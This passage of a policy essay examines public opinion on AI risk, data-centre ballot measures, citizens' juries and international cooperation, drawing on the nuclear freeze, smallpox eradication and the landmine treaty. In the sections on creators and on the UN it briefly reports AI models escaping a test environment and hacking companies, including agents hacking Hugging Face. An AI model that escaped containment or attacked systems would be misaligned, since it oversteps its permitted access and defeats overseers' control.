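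Volunteers took resolutions for a nuclear weapons freeze to town meetings, churches, city councils and state legislatures. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed one. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, according to Wittner, though the historians Hewitt and Lawson put the crowd at 750,000. That autumn, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate, voted on the freeze in referendums. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes.

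Support was harder to win in Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but amendments had weakened the text, and the resolution could only urge the president to negotiate. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution. Maar argues that politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections and then compromised on its demand.

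### Whether the campaign moved Reagan

In spring 1982 the White House created an interdepartmental group to counter the nuclear freeze campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Officials toured the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, although an FBI report found that the Soviet Union did not control it. An unsigned memo from December 1982 proposed using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, many of whom supported the freeze.

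In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar thinks it took away the freeze campaign's momentum by offering frightened people another hope of protection from nuclear attack. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

Wittner nevertheless considers the campaign a success. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, often met Western peace campaigners and adopted several of their ideas. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, replies that the campaign faded before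 the 1984 election and did not influence policy in Reagan's second term. Reagan had also favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so he may not have needed persuading.

President George H. W. Bush attributed the arms treaties to American military strength, saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." Wittner counters in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that officials did listen to the campaign, and that former Soviet leaders deny having been intimidated by American strength.

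The White House papers contradict Bush on whether anyone listened. But they also include advice from an aide, James Cicconi, to adopt the campaign's language to win over its supporters, so Reagan's softer speeches are weak evidence that his policy had changed. The campaign probably had more effect on timing. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, an early 1982 article, warned that public opinion could push the White House into talks on long-range weapons sooner than it wanted, and those talks opened in June. The major treaties followed in 1987 and 1991, after the campaign had weakened and Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Public pressure seems to have made arms control politically useful to Reagan, but it did not bring about the freeze itself.

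### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican majority is not quite certain. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

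Other pollsters asked about specific remedies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, offered four options on the pace of AI development. On its website, *#TeamHuman*, the online video makers' campaign Team Human cites a September poll of voters by the progressive group Data for Progress. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports on another survey of voters.

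| Source | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labow | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US AI companies should do, with four options | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Making companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
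| Team Human | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% support |
| Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

Support for restraint therefore ranges from 30 to 86 per cent, depending on the question. Only 30 per cent chose to stop AI development when they could choose to slow it instead, yet 68 per cent supported a pause combined with a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who prefer a slowdown may support a pause when a poll offers no middle option. The surveys used different samples and described different policies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of wording. That would require giving random halves of one sample different versions of the same question. Even so, a campaign that relies on the 68 per cent could lose many of those supporters to a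 milder bill.

The 86 per cent is more impressive because the question included a downside. But most respondents would not notice any loss from a slower AI industry. They might answer differently if the downside were China catching up or a new medicine arriving later.

People also rarely name AI unprompted. For *Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In September 2026, 31 per cent named an economic problem, 30 per cent the government or poor leadership, and 10 per cent immigration. Only 1 per cent named the advancement of computers or technology, the closest category to AI. The share of people whose main concern is AI is probably somewhat higher, because someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs". Even so, far fewer people put technology first than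 the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They favoured limits on development in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four attempts to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of these 40 measures were only advisory. In the remaining vote, Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for large developments.

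Most of the evidence suggests that these votes were about power bills, water and land. Residents complained about noise and about how much electricity, water and land data centres use (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Other reports add concerns about local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

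Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. These limits apply regardless of what a building is used for, so one that stored family photographs would need the same approval as one that trained a frontier model. A dangerous model could also run in a building below all three limits.

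Some voters may have used the only AI-related measure on their ballot to express a wider unease, but the results can't show how many. The towns were also not a random sample, since many of the measures came from residents who had already organised against a project. Wider surveys suggest the opposition extends beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building data centres. Sherrod Brown, who made the subject central to his campaign, won Ohio's Senate race.

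In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) noted in March that progressives and Trump supporters were opposing data centres together, and thought this local resistance might grow into a national movement. A coalition on advanced AI risk could meet many concerned people through these campaigns, but it would have to make a separate case to them about advanced AI. Claiming the 40 results as votes for AI safety would misrepresent why people voted.

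### Creators, unions and churches

Team Human asks people to sign a statement saying that AI is advancing faster than anyone can control. It ends, "we call for a global slowdown through international agreements." The campaign wants governments to track the specialised chips that frontier models need and to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signers give a postcode so that the campaign can also send their names to their own representatives, who have more reason to listen to constituents than to celebrities.

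The video makers who joined have more than 300 million subscribers between them, about a quarter of whom follow the engineer Mark Rober. That total counts people more than once if they follow several channels, and subscribers don't necessarily agree with the creators about AI. The creators give different reasons for signing. One mentions AI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a company, another wants to protect the environment, and a third is worried about misinformation. A global slowdown would address the first concern much more directly than the other two. The campaign's strength is that it reaches people who would never read a policy paper, through creators they already like.

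Unions can also stop work. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. Actors also struck that year and won rules on consent and pay when a studio makes a digital copy of them. These agreements protect jobs and do little about loss of control, but a union can enforce them, unlike a petition. In the 1980s, 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO backed the nuclear freeze, although the labour movement had been fairly hawkish during the Cold War. The AFL-CIO has been more careful to keep its own list of demands on AI.

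Churches gave the nuclear freeze campaign much of its moral authority. The Catholic bishops condemned the arms race in a pastoral letter, and a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one, even though some of their best-known preachers opposed it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) calls for serious attention to warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival, although most of the document is about human dignity, work, truth and war. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution.

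Conservative churches and progressive unions have signed joint declarations on AI, much as they once both supported the nuclear freeze. They still disagree about abortion, and opponents could try to use that issue to split them, as the Reagan White House tried to.

### When people have time to deliberate

Polls usually record people's views before they have thought much about a subject. In a citizens' jury, a small group that broadly reflects the population questions experts for several days and then decides.

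In 2019 British researchers ran two five-day juries of 18 people each on whether it matters more that an AI system is accurate or that it can explain its decisions. The jurors compared three systems that balanced the two differently, in stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, job recruitment and criminal justice. They favoured accuracy in the medical cases but valued explanation at least as much in the others, partly because it helps people find and correct bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew on the juries for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to take the context into account.

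The votes don't show how much the jurors changed their minds. Deliberation can change opinions a great deal on other subjects. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing policy at America in One Room. Among Republicans there, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Opinions on AI might change even more, because people have had less time to form them. Jurors might also follow whichever expert spoke best, so the choice of speakers would matter a lot.

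Anthropic tried a cheaper method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot online and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions. Researchers turned the results into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The next year, Anthropic added a disability rights principle from the project to the set it used for its commercial model Claude 3.

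Decision-makers acted on both exercises, though Anthropic did so only modestly. But the online participants did not discuss anything with one another, and Anthropic chose their question, which was how a chatbot should behave. The juries considered AI in hospitals, offices and courts. Neither group had to decide what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable in return for faster medical research, which is the judgement that people writing rules on frontier models most need from the public.

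### Consent that makes a rule last

Ireland showed how deliberation and voting can settle an issue that politicians were afraid to address. In 2016 and 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended replacing it. A parliamentary committee studied their report, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. Parliament had arranged in advance for the government to respond to the recommendations, so ministers couldn't quietly ignore them. Public opinion had been changing for years, and the ban might have ended without the assembly, but the process made it hard for the losing side to claim that a few politicians had imposed the result.

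The United States has no national referendum, so a federal AI rule would need another source of legitimacy. AI companies are poorly placed to provide it, since 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The political parties are not much better placed. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A randomly chosen panel might have more credibility than the companies or either party, particularly if Congress promised to vote on its recommendations. This is a guess, because Congress has not tried it on AI.

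### Whether politicians should listen

Sceptics can point to the nuclear freeze as evidence that broad support can be shallow. Support for the freeze averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983, much like support for AI rules today, yet Reagan, who opposed it, won re-election easily a year later. In a Newsweek poll from spring 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, but 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign for one. Senators who oppose AI rules probably have little to fear from voters who put the economy first.

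One reply is that salience can rise quickly. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, as job losses and misuse become personal to voters. That is a bold forecast, given that 1 per cent of people named AI in September. A better reply is that shallow support still helps. It won't force reluctant legislators to act, but it gives willing ones reason to think they are unlikely to lose their seats by voting for a safety standard.

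The public may also focus on the wrong risks. Banning a data centre in a town does almost nothing about loss of control. McGuire adds that if politicians wait until anger peaks, they may rush out rules that protect nobody and damage the American industry. But the public's priorities are closer to the evidence than this suggests. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Researchers' strongest evidence of harm so far is also for misuse. Voters can also demand that someone test the models and leave the design of the tests to specialists.

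Experts are plainly better than the public at estimating how likely an AI accident is, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how large a chance of one other people should have to accept, or for what benefit. Some people still argue that experts should decide everything, because few citizens can assess a frontier model. Defence specialists made a similar claim about nuclear strategy until the nuclear freeze campaign made the subject a matter for town meetings.

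After a long public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. In 1988, the Health and Safety Executive, a British regulator, published the levels of risk it considered tolerable. For a member of the public living near a large industrial plant, the upper limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The same limit would be far too loose for a disaster that killed everyone, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. The people who would bear that risk have as good a claim as engineers to choose a stricter limit.

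## Working across borders

Most of the people exposed to advanced AI risk live outside the United States and China and have no vote in either country. Their governments can encourage the two powers to cooperate, or they can make rules with other willing states and hope the two powers follow. The first approach succeeded with smallpox, which the Soviet Union and the United States both worked to eradicate during the Cold War. The second succeeded in 1997, when a large group of states banned landmines without the United States, Russia or China.

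### How rivals eradicated smallpox

The main form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's member states to eradicate the disease worldwide. His government had only just returned to the organisation after a long boycott. WHO adopted the goal the next year but spent only about $100,000 a year on it, while the United States put its money into a campaign against malaria. In 1966 member states narrowly approved about $2.4 million a year for a more intensive programme. When the programme began in January 1967, smallpox was still spreading within 31 countries. That year the disease infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million.

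The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine between 1958 and 1979, in a freeze-dried form that survived tropical heat. The United States paid for campaigns in about 20 countries of West and Central Africa and lent staff, including Donald Henderson, who ran the eradication programme for WHO. His teams began with mass vaccination. Later they relied on finding each outbreak quickly, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them, which worked even where many people had no immunity. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

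According to the official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), international donors spent about $98 million on the smallpox eradication programme from 1967 to 1979, and the affected countries spent about $200 million. The United States had been spending around $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks at home, so two years of those precautions cost about as much as eradicating the disease.

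That saving helps explain why the rivals cooperated. Both had rid themselves of smallpox but had to keep vaccinating, because a traveller could bring it back. In the winter of 1959–60, a traveller returning from India brought it to Moscow, and Soviet officials vaccinated millions of people in response. Eradication would end this expense for both countries, and neither would lose anything if the other benefited too.

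Results were also easy to check. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, has no animal host and leaves scars on most survivors, so an inspector could test a government's claims by visiting villages and looking at people's faces. WHO set vaccine standards and had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test samples, so countries could take a dispute about a weak batch to a laboratory rather than to diplomats. International commissions examined each country before WHO certified it as free of the disease.

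Political will would not have been enough without these advantages. The malaria campaign had far more American money, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide, and WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969.

Cooperation on eradicating smallpox did not depend on trust between the Soviet and American governments, or create much of it. Throughout the programme, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, as former Soviet scientists disclosed years later. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. The two governments could still work together on the disease because inspectors could verify each step without relying on either side's word about anything else.

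### A ban on landmines without the great powers

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a soldier or a child steps on it, and it can remain dangerous for decades after a war. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first discussed mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where any state could block a decision. In May 1996 those talks produced new restrictions but no ban.

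Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text, and a core group that included Norway, South Africa and Mexico guided the negotiations. Only states that endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final conference in Oslo, which could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. At the conference, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

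In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It took effect in March 1999, after 40 of them had ratified it. Members may not use, make, store or transfer the mines. They had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, although many have needed extensions. They have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, and over 30 countries have finished clearing their land. The treaty is legally binding, but no authority can punish a member that breaks it.

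The treaty had a considerable but uneven effect on countries outside it. The number of states making antipersonnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and the open trade largely ended. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that the treaty changed what even non-members consider acceptable. The United States has barely used the mines since 1991, though it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. Russia, the clearest counterexample, has laid huge numbers in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, which was a treaty member.

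The campaign's research project, Landmine Monitor, recorded more than 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and 6,279 in 2024. The early counts missed many cases, so the fall between 1999 and 2013 was probably larger than these figures show. Some of the fall came from the end of wars, as in Angola, and much of the later rise came from new fighting. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had the most casualties in 2024. The treaty contributed to the fall because the mines its members destroyed can no longer hurt anyone, but no one has measured how much it contributed.

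### Leaving the treaty under threat

No country left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because they feared a Russian attack, and Finland soon followed. The treaty requires six months' notice. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

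The mine ban treaty has not collapsed. About 160 states remain in it, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the five that left had more reason than almost any other member to want mines. A country with no dangerous neighbour gave up little by promising not to use them, so the fact that it kept its promise was weak evidence of what it would do under threat.

The same would apply to a treaty on AI. A state without a frontier company gives up nothing today by promising not to build superintelligence. It would give up far more by keeping that promise if a hostile neighbour were about to build it, and the landmine case suggests that some members would then leave. Six months' notice might also be too long or too short. It would give other members some warning, but a company could train a new frontier model in that time.

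### American and Chinese talks on AI

Much of the preparation for cooperation across borders took place in unofficial meetings. Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. They proposed several red lines in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

In April 2026, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described the visit in *Ahead of Beijing*. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems, and Kelly presented a method from intelligence work for spotting warning signs of a crisis. All three spoke as private individuals, although Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff and Beall at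 the Pentagon. They concluded there was a basis for structured dialogue. They named no Chinese participants or points of agreement, which is normal for private talks but means readers cannot check the conclusion from the account.

For the Singapore Consensus, Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The second meeting led to a research agenda from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The agenda covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and, as a new fourth area, helping society withstand failures. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that rivals can agree on research priorities "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual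 property. Smallpox eradication offered rivals a similar shared gain. However, they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which means that companies lacked a strong enough reason to use them, and better research cannot supply that reason.

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began under President Biden, when officials met once in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi took up AI again in 2026. At the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

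The summit nevertheless produced two new arrangements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

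Neither government has made clear what would count as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is also uncertain what each would tell the other. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese bank by mistake, Beijing would probably want a call within hours, but Washington might prefer to keep quiet about a model that escaped from a test and did no damage in China. Unless the two governments agree on what should trigger a call, the one embarrassed by an incident will decide whether to disclose it.

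Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Officials who already know one another can act faster in an emergency. But regular talks can easily lapse, and the Geneva talks of 2024 never had a second round.

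Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows how loose the understanding is. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The difference matters because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", but no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans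 in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

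### What the smallpox programme had that these talks lack

Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. He thinks treaties are too ambitious while the countries disagree about which risks are most serious, but that doing nothing would be worse. US-Soviet cooperation on smallpox supports his claim about trust. It is also evidence against Chatham House's worry that cooperation may have to wait for a crisis, since neither superpower had a smallpox emergency when the programme began.

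The two governments share an interest in preventing some AI disasters, such as a terrorist using a model to make a virus or a system escaping everyone's control. Their interests diverge over how fast to develop more capable models. Ending smallpox saved both countries money, whereas slowing AI development would require each to give up an advantage it hopes to gain. The smallpox campaign is therefore a good model for sharing safety research and warnings about terrorists, but a poor one for halting AI development.

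Verification is harder too. Inspectors could recognise smallpox by its rash, but they can't tell from outside a data centre what a company is training there. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, which would reveal a large training run but not how safely the company was conducting it. A government would also have to let foreign inspectors near some of its most valuable secrets.

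The talks also have no equivalent of WHO, with a budget, staff and laboratories that both sides accept. Singapore comes closest to being a neutral host, but it runs meetings and does not carry out inspections. A modest first step might be a jointly funded laboratory that tests whether safeguards stop models from helping to make biological weapons. Both countries would benefit from the results, and neither would have to hand over its best model if the laboratory used publicly available ones. Even this would need care, because the results could help attackers find weaknesses in the safeguards.

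### Summits and scientific reports

Smaller states have been more active in building forums open to many countries. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the possibility of catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to stop developing a model if they could not keep those risks below agreed limits. These promises were voluntary, but outsiders could measure the companies against them.

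Later summits drew more signatures and focused less on catastrophe. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States joined again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, signing a declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The summits have probably gained signatories partly by requiring less of them, a trade-off that domestic coalitions also face when they recruit widely.

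The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report aims to establish what researchers know and where they disagree, and it does not recommend policies. A government without AI specialists can use it to check companies' claims. Shared evidence can change policy, as it did for the ozone layer, but DuPont was already facing a treaty when it accepted the ozone scientists' findings, and no AI developer faces a comparable one.

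Cross-border cooperation has also produced a network of public institutes that test AI models. Its members include Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya, the EU and the United States, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods. The network is one of the few international partnerships on AI already in operation, though China is not a member.

### The United Nations in September 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a dialogue in which all member states can discuss AI policy. The resolution limits both to civilian uses, and the panel's findings are meant to inform policy, not prescribe it. In February 2026 the assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, but the panel has a mandate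 from nearly every country, including many that no frontier company consults.

AI dominated the opening week of the assembly that September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the events from the viewpoint of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads. On Monday, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. Trump opposed putting AI under any kind of global governance. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

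Three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced the dialogue with China. He therefore seems to object more to international bodies with authority over American companies than to discussing the risks. That is discouraging for the UN but leaves some room for agreements between the two countries.

Finland led a declaration on AI eight months after leaving the landmine treaty. Both choices make sense for a country with a long border with Russia and no frontier AI company, since mines might help to defend it and uncontrolled American or Chinese AI would not. But the declaration requires Finland to give up very little, so it is better evidence of the government's worries than of what it would sacrifice.

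### What the processes have produced

European institutions, rather than the summits or the UN, produced the binding rules on AI that reach across borders. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets states exempt national security and sets no limits on frontier models. The EU's AI Act is more demanding for companies. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, wherever it is based.

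| Process | Main product by December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities from 2025 and 2026 | None, and its authors state that it is not a policy document |
| US–China talks | A dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken understanding on military decisions | None |
| AI summits | Four declarations and the companies' promises in Seoul | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Full reviews of the evidence in 2025 and 2026 | None |
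| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific advice and a forum for all member states | States need not follow the advice |
| Declaration by 22 countries | A call for human control of AI | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties on states to protect rights when they use or regulate AI | Binding on states that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| EU AI Act | Duties on companies that sell models in the EU | Binding, with fines |

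### What middle powers hold

The middle powers' strongest asset is their place in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the finished processors. If these suppliers acted together, they could in principle refuse to serve any data centre that did not accept inspections.

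In practice they would have trouble doing so. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government legal power over where the company may sell them. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the United States for their defence. Refusing to sell new machines would also not affect chips already in use, so it would slow the next generation of models much more than the current one. Withholding repairs and spare parts would work faster. Either threat gives the great powers a reason to build their own replacements, as China is already trying to do.

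Market access is easier to use than an international agreement, because a government can decide who sells on its territory without persuading its neighbours. One of Aguirre's four demands is that countries exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. To take invented figures, suppose that a group of countries provides 25 per cent of a company's profits. The company would gain by complying with a testing rule that cost it 5 per cent of its total profits, but it would gain by leaving if the rule were a halt that cost it half of its expected profits. Countries with this much leverage can therefore secure better testing, but probably not a halt. A company that keeps its model out of Europe can also still train it in California, so market rules protect people from faulty products better than from a loss of control during development.

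Data and talent give countries less leverage. Britain's health service has unusually complete medical records, and India and Canada train many AI researchers. But a company that cannot get one country's records can look for another's, and researchers can move to where the chips and salaries are. Governments could use these assets to build up their own safety institutes, which would at least give them independent advice.

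Middle powers mostly lack a frontier company, as well as the chips and capital to create one quickly. In June 2026 they learned how exposed this leaves them. Less than two weeks after Anthropic offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), Washington also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model, before lifting the restrictions on both companies. If a country's hospitals and banks depend on such a model, Washington may decide when they lose access, whereas a government that bars a model to protect its citizens can at least choose the timing.

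### Proposals to act together, and the sceptics

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned middle powers at Davos in January 2026 that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies this warning to AI, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds growing recognition of the need to cooperate and calls for Britain to help.

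Governments disagree about how to use this combined weight. Some want to pool money for a frontier model of their own, some want to control a vital part of the supply chain, and others would rather adopt foreign AI quickly. Winter-Levy thinks the right choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have the means and the motive to ration access, and countries without leverage will suffer most. Controlling part of the supply chain is useful in almost every future he considers. But access and safety are different aims, and a government could use all its leverage to guarantee access to Mythos and have none left to demand proper testing.

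Sceptics doubt that middle powers have much leverage. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after a summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, which he called "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling". In *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (2026), the Indian politician Manish Tewari argues that these countries depend on an order run by great powers, and that they can criticise this order but not shape it. An earlier, more liberal order gave them some part in setting norms in return for their support, and he implies that this bargain has weakened.

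The history of landmines mostly favours the sceptics, although Canada and Norway succeeded without Washington. Dozens of the states that signed in 1997 owned mines, so the treaty removed millions of weapons even though the great powers stayed out. Each mine destroyed was a gain, whatever other countries did. The 22 countries that signed the AI declaration have no frontier models to give up, so a ban among them would remove nothing dangerous today. It would affect the companies that build those models only through pressure on Washington and Beijing. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek guardrails against loss of control, but concludes that it needs the United States and China on board.

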